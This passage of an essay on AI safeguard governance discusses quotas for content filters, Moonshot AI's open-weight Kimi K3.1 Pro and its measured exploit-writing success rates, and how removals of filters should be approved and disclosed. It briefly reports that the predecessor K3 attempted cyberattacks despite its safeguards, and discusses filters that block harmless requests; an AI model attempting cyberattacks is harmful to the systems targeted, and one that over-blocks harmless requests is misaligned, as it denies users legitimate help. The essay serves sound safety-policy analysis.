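A quota at least makes people look for safeguards to remove, and it gives that job to whoever wants to add one. But any removal satisfies the quota, no matter how much protection is lost. In the invented example, a team that wanted to add a fifth safeguard could drop either A, which would let one more attack through, or C, which would let 360 more through. The team might drop C if the department that owned it had less influence than the one that owned A.

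People can also meet a quota without simplifying anything, by merging two rules into one long rule or by splitting a rule in advance so they have an extra one to remove. A team that has found a useless filter may keep it until the team wants to add something else. After a real attack, the team may delay a necessary safeguard while it looks for an existing one to remove.

Limiting the safeguards' total burden would be better than limiting their number. The company might decide that the whole stack may block no more than 1,500 harmless requests in a million. Adding a filter that blocks another 200 would then require eliminating 200 false blocks elsewhere, most likely by narrowing A. The company should relax even this limit if every safeguard in the stack turns out to be worth its false blocks.

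### Taking out the hazard

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hazard itself, as Kletz recommended for chemical plants. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is an *open-weight* model, which anyone may download and run. The company can't monitor those copies or make their users keep a filter switched on. It also can't recall them, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. According to TechInformed, British and American government testers had also found that the safeguards on the model's predecessor, K3, didn't stop K3 from attempting cyberattacks.

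Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model's hacking skills rose steadily during this training, although nobody had set out to teach them. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

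It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run arbitrary code. The version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model on 81%.

K3 had reached 33.3%, so the cuts reversed only about a sixth of the gain from further training. Much of the skill evidently comes with being good at programming. Moonshot could remove dangerous material from the training data, but it couldn't remove the general ability without making the model worse at the job people want it for.

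Moonshot argues that it didn't need to go lower. It wanted to avoid extending what attackers could already do, and it points out that closed models available for at least three months are better at hacking. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old, unreviewed code. These are reasonable arguments for releasing the model, but they wouldn't justify dropping safeguards on the version Moonshot runs itself, because a model that solves 81% of these tasks is still a considerable hazard.

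The comparison is still useful to other companies because Moonshot measured the same model with and without one change and published both numbers. If a future cut lowered the score to 10%, a company could repeat its leave-one-out tests and might find that some of its hacking filters now caught little.

### Who decides and what to publish

Removing a filter usually benefits a company, because customers see fewer refusals and the computing bill falls. That doesn't make the removal wrong, but the people who are responsible for sales shouldn't be the ones to approve it. The team that runs the filter also has an interest in the decision, since its budget may depend on keeping the filter.

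For a safeguard against mild harms, the owner could decide whether to remove it, with one colleague from outside the team checking the figures. For a safeguard against mass casualties, a committee whose pay doesn't depend on the product should decide, and an outside tester should repeat the main experiment. The committee should sign the decision as a group so that the engineer who proposed it doesn't take the blame. The recombiner decision was similarly divided between industry, a regulator and a separate advisory committee.

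A committee that is accountable only for missed attacks will tend to refuse every removal, because it has no reason to avoid false blocks. It should be accountable for both and give written reasons when it refuses a removal. Setting the standard for removal before the test also helps. For example, the committee could agree to remove a safeguard if the upper limit of the estimated increase in missed attacks is below two in 10,000.

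After removing a safeguard, the company should publish what it changed, which threat the safeguard addressed, and the rates of misses and false blocks before and after. It should also report whether the testers could adapt their attacks and how many attacks the test included, since "one extra miss" means little without that number. Anthropic left out the miss rates when it narrowed its biology filter.

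Publishing some details of a removal would help attackers. Meta announced which violations its filters would stop checking for, and a company could do the same damage by announcing a gap in its weapons filters while it is still testing the change. The company can instead give the test attacks and exact thresholds to an outside tester confidentially, and publish the summary once the removal is complete.

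The company should also publish at least an outline of the removals it rejected. A list of ten proposed removals, with the test results that ruled out eight of them, would let outsiders see whether the company kept its remaining safeguards because someone had checked that they were needed.
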